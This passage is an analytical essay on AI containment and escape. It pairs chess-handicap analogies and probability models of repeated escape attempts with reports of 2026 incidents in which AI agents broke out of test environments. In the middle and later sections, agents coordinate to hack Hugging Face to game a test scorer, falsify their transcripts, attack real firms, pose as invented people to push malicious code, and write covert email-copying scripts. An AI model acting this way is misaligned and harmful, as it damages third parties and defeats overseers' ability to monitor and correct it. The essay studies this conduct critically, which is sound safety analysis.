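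The Elo formula supports them, because it predicts results from the players' ratings without using their moves. But those ratings come from large numbers of earlier games under the same rules, and the formula assumes that both sides start with all their pieces. Its predictions for titotal's games at queen odds would have been wrong nine times out of ten. A skeptic can also predict a winner without knowing the moves, since Stockfish with only a king would lose to any competent player.

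Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a good answer to people who won't worry until they see a detailed escape plan. They still need evidence about how much skill matters in the contest and how large a handicap the AI starts with.

### Where chess misleads

In chess, both players can see the whole board and know all the rules. A player who starts without a rook can't bring in a replacement from outside the game, recruit the opponent's pieces or hide the fact that a game is being played. One LessWrong reader argued that an intelligent agent with few resources would avoid an open fight and instead cooperate, make allies and gather strength in secret. If this worked, the agent would have eliminated its disadvantage before anyone thought to measure it.

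Unlike chess players, people can also change the rules. Another reader, who thought human institutions would be easy to bring down, gave the example of Operation Bernhard, in which Nazi Germany forged British banknotes on a huge scale. Someone replied that a government could have issued more secure notes and used tax records to reverse suspicious gains. The Bank of England did stop issuing notes of £10 and above in 1943.

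Changing the rules helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and a barrier may have a flaw that its designers don't know about. Suppose overseers calculate that an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past a barrier that works as designed. If there is also a 1% chance that the barrier has a flaw the AI will certainly find, the true risk is about 1%, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Finding and fixing the flaw would reduce that risk far more than making the barrier ten times stronger against known attacks, which would hardly change it.

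### One success is enough

A chess match adds up the results of many games, so a player who wins one game in a hundred loses the match. In containment, that single win may be all the AI needs. If it makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

titotal's own record shows how persistence can pay off for the player with the worse chances, since the one win at rook odds came after about 50 games.

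Detection can end the series early. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that overseers notice a failed one and stop the system for good. If the attempts could otherwise go on indefinitely, the chance of an eventual escape is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1%, a limit of 300 attempts makes almost no difference to this result unless d is extremely small.

| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Chance that one of up to 300 attempts succeeds |
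|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even unreliable detection is therefore very useful, as long as overseers act on it. If they treat each failure as a harmless bug and restart the system, it can keep trying. Stopping one copy also does little if other copies are making the same attempts elsewhere.

The 95% depends on the attempts being independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that the barrier has any usable gap, repeating the same attack 300 times leaves the total chance of success at 1%. An AI that learns from its failures could exceed both figures, because its chance would rise with each attempt.

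### Who is the opponent?

In the odds games, the humans had to play alone. Kaufman wrote that the bot without a knight almost never lost except to cheaters, who secretly use another chess program, or because of technical trouble. The cheater's program doesn't have to be better than Leela, because its user has an extra knight. If overseers may use AI too, they can add its abilities to their advantage in resources. titotal similarly concluded that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent rogue AI.

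Barak and Edelman rest their case on this kind of contest, between AI systems with long-term goals and humans helped by short-term AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if powerful long-term systems were so much better in several key fields that anyone relying on short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They doubt the gap would be that large, partly because engineers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system.

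Barak and Edelman think that prevention, the equivalent of locking doors against burglars, may work better than many AI safety researchers expect. They also think research on prevention would be useful in any case, because it would protect us from human criminals.

Their main example is formally verified software. A fairly simple program can check every step of the proof that comes with such software, but writing the proof is slow. In 2009, researchers in Australia verified seL4, the core of an operating system. It has roughly 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The core of Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. AI assistants that could write such proofs quickly would let people verify far more of the software that confines an AI.

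But overseers would have to trust the assistants. A chess cheat can rely on a program that has no stake in the game, while the same company may have built both an AI assistant and the system it guards against, and trained them in much the same way. If both have picked up the same unwanted goal, the assistant might help the system instead of the overseers.

Barak and Edelman argue that a short-term assistant wouldn't develop such a goal. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test and also writes some of the tests. It could deliberately write a faulty test, accept a low reward for that task, and collect easy rewards later. They think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded sacrificing one task for the next. This is a reasonable argument about training on short, separate tasks, but it gets weaker as developers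 train systems on jobs with hundreds of steps, where giving something up early can increase the final reward.

Verified software partly avoids the problem, because overseers don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. A sound checker will reject a false proof, even one submitted by an assistant with bad intentions. Overseers still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior and that the proof hasn't left out something about the hardware, as happened with the codes that attackers broke by timing a computer.

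Much of an overseer's work also produces results that come with no proof to check. An assistant that reads a system's records and reports finding nothing suspicious may be right, mistaken or lying, and its report would look the same in each case.

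## What do the unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026 show?

In 2026 this debate gained its first detailed records of real escapes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of organizations unconnected to their tasks. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking skill, in which developers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The organizations that ran the tests also wrote most of the accounts, so they were partly judging themselves, although outside investigators examined much of the largest case.

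### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access and intended each agent to work alone. But they could install software from an internal store that many agents shared.

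According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then turned the store into a message board, got through it to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

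According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

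The agents did all this for a better test score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

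OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so hundreds of agents had broken into another company to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. Like the chess program that played worse the longer it searched, they put enormous effort into a plan based on a mistaken view of their opponent.

### Seven weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The company's own reports give their dates.

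| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an early message board and reaching the internet | Kept training the models |
| June 27 | An alert led security staff to a test whose agents were using the board | Decided the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the software store | Took the store offline, repaired it, and resumed tests on July 7 |
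| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had taken control of a research cluster | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

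A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. This was 55 days after the first unauthorized internet access on May 26.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut the agents off on July 13. It had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Early on July 12, many of the agents had already stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

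Detection helps only if overseers then stop the system. OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before the attack and each time let the work continue or restarted it. The staff who saw the message board in May and June understood part of what was happening, but the leaders who dealt with the July 5 break-in didn't know how important it was. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

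### What 1,200 agents could do together

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Agents shared tools and discoveries, left notes that remained after their runs ended, and divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. This supports MIRI's reply to Gilligan's Island, that copies which share what they learn are more dangerous than a lone genius. But the agents sometimes coordinated badly, ignoring one another's requests to pause and breaking their own machines in failed experiments. METR couldn't tell how much the teamwork helped in the end, because the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

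Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This counts against Barak and Edelman's argument that a system trained on separate tasks wouldn't sacrifice one for another. Their argument still partly holds, because many of the volunteers had little to lose. The agents that recruited them looked for ones that had almost used up their computing budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

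The agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases it saw were small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while METR says the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it studied. The two accounts conflict unless OpenAI and METR mean different records. This matters because overseers can't reconstruct an escape from logs the system can rewrite.

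METR had too much material for three people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search most of it. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. METR called its AI helpers "often-unreliable" and said they had missed some of the tampering. It did not suggest that they had covered anything up, but it had little choice except to rely on a model it was investigating.

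### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations over the course of six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

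The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and the software ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security tools removed it about an hour later. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation. It took the date, 2026, as part of the proof.
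- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after working out that the company was real.

Anthropic sees these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It also notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. The company has an interest in both points. The operational explanation seems right about how the models got out, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model kept going after it knew what had happened.

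The earliest case dated from April, and no one noticed it for about three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three cases within two days. The two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't detected anything, which suggests that other companies' logs may contain more cases that no one has noticed.

### The maintainer who said no

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of its own on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in all against real people and organizations.

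In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

This is the closest thing yet to a real AI-box game, and the human won. The maintainer had some advantages over Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, such as being able to take time, ask others, and walk away. A member of the public who suspected the code also examined it safely on an isolated machine. But AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

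AISI's security team then noticed data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, three days after the behavior began. It relied on general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the agents as they worked.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong (21%), as did 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). We can't treat these as reliable rates for each model, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules. In others, agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

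### After the summer

More cases emerged in the autumn, but the evidence for them is weaker. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an incident, and it doesn't mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 cases public. It also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its isolated environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing automatically stopped the run, which continued for two more hours. No court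 has tested these claims. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces the same risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026). If the account of September 20 is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting a runaway agent since July but still took too long to stop one.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a secondhand account in Russian, reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the real mathematics test. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognized the copy and went back to the live one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't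 confirm this.

An agent can also prepare a harmful action without carrying it out. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI wasn't sure why the agent had written them.

### Intelligence, mistakes or numbers?

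| Case | Skill of the agents | Mistakes in the setup | Number of agents | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: found unknown flaws | Impossible tasks, a shared store, ignored warnings | About 1,200, pooling their work | Hugging Face, and later an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Basic techniques were enough | An open internet connection | Six separate runs | The registry's security tools in one case, and the model itself in another |
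| AISI | Moderate: sustained deception, which failed | Open internet by choice, no live monitoring, some faulty prompts | Mostly one, with others reusing its work | A maintainer, then an alert |

Intelligence mattered at OpenAI, since a much weaker model couldn't have found those flaws. But the company's two models allow a rough comparison. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them think longer.

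Afterward, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second AI that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are the company's own results, obtained with hindsight. If they are correct, the same intelligence can be far more or less dangerous depending on the instructions and software around it. But part of the reduction comes from the model following its instructions, so we can't credit all of it to outside restraint.

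### A network attack in 32 steps

To see what greater capability adds by itself, we need to test models of different ability against the same obstacle. AISI's simulated attack on a company's network comes closest to this. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
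|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| A later version of Mythos Preview | | 6 of 10 |

The small rise from 16 steps to 22 took the success rate from zero to 30%. Small gains can have large effects when an attack requires a long chain of steps. Suppose every step has the same chance s of success and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then s³². A system that succeeds at 96.3% of steps finishes 30% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4% finishes 60% of the time. Improving each step by about two percentage points therefore doubles the chance of a complete break-in. Even if a skeptic is right that returns are diminishing on each step, the danger could still double.

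But ten attempts is a very small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. We can be more confident that both versions are better than Opus 4.6 than that the later version is better than the earlier one.

The simulation also had no defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The curve therefore measures how well agents break in when no one resists, but containment consists mostly of resistance. The Hugging Face attack adds one real case, in which agents got deep into a company's production systems and its staff removed them after two and a half days.

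To survive, an escaped system would also need to copy itself. In 2025, AISI's RepliBench tested 20 groups of skills that this would require. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only 9 groups. Models could rent computers and steal weights protected by simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Those results are old for this field. In the 2026 cases, Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out, and AISI says its agents didn't try to break into AISI's other systems.

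### Two ways to read the year

Narayanan, Kapoor and Hanson don't appear to have published a detailed response to these events, but their earlier arguments suggest what a skeptic might say.

Ordinary security could have prevented most of these actions. Agents used passwords that people had left exposed, a store that too many of them shared, and a connection that someone forgot to close. OpenAI concluded that old principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, remain as vital as ever, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. People found and stopped the agents, and none of them gained lasting power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The California lawsuit provides some of the legal pressure that Hanson expects to keep owners careful, though it came four months after the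 attack. But OpenAI already had strong reason to avoid such an embarrassment, and it still didn't act on the warnings.

Critics of the skeptics can reply that containment failed well before superintelligence. Agents that spent days on an imaginary obstacle and crashed their own machines still got out of a leading laboratory's isolated environment more than once. This is strong evidence that escape takes much less than the skeptics' arguments about long-range planning and physical experiments suggest. Stuart Russell called the events "significant loss of control", and OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot". Amodei, the head of a rival company, went further in September, forecasting that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that some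 people suspected AI when several American companies and the aviation authority suffered outages in November, but investigators pointed to ordinary technical faults.

I think the critics are right about escape, but the evidence on takeover is much weaker than either side might like. The agents gained no lasting power, but they were after a test score, so we learn little about what they could have gained if they had wanted power. The evidence on detection has the same problem. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed falsifying their transcripts wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and none mentioned hiding from people. They also acted conspicuously, knocking out OpenAI's software store. AISI's agent did try to deceive people, but they were strangers on the internet, and its overseers noticed it because it used an anonymity network.
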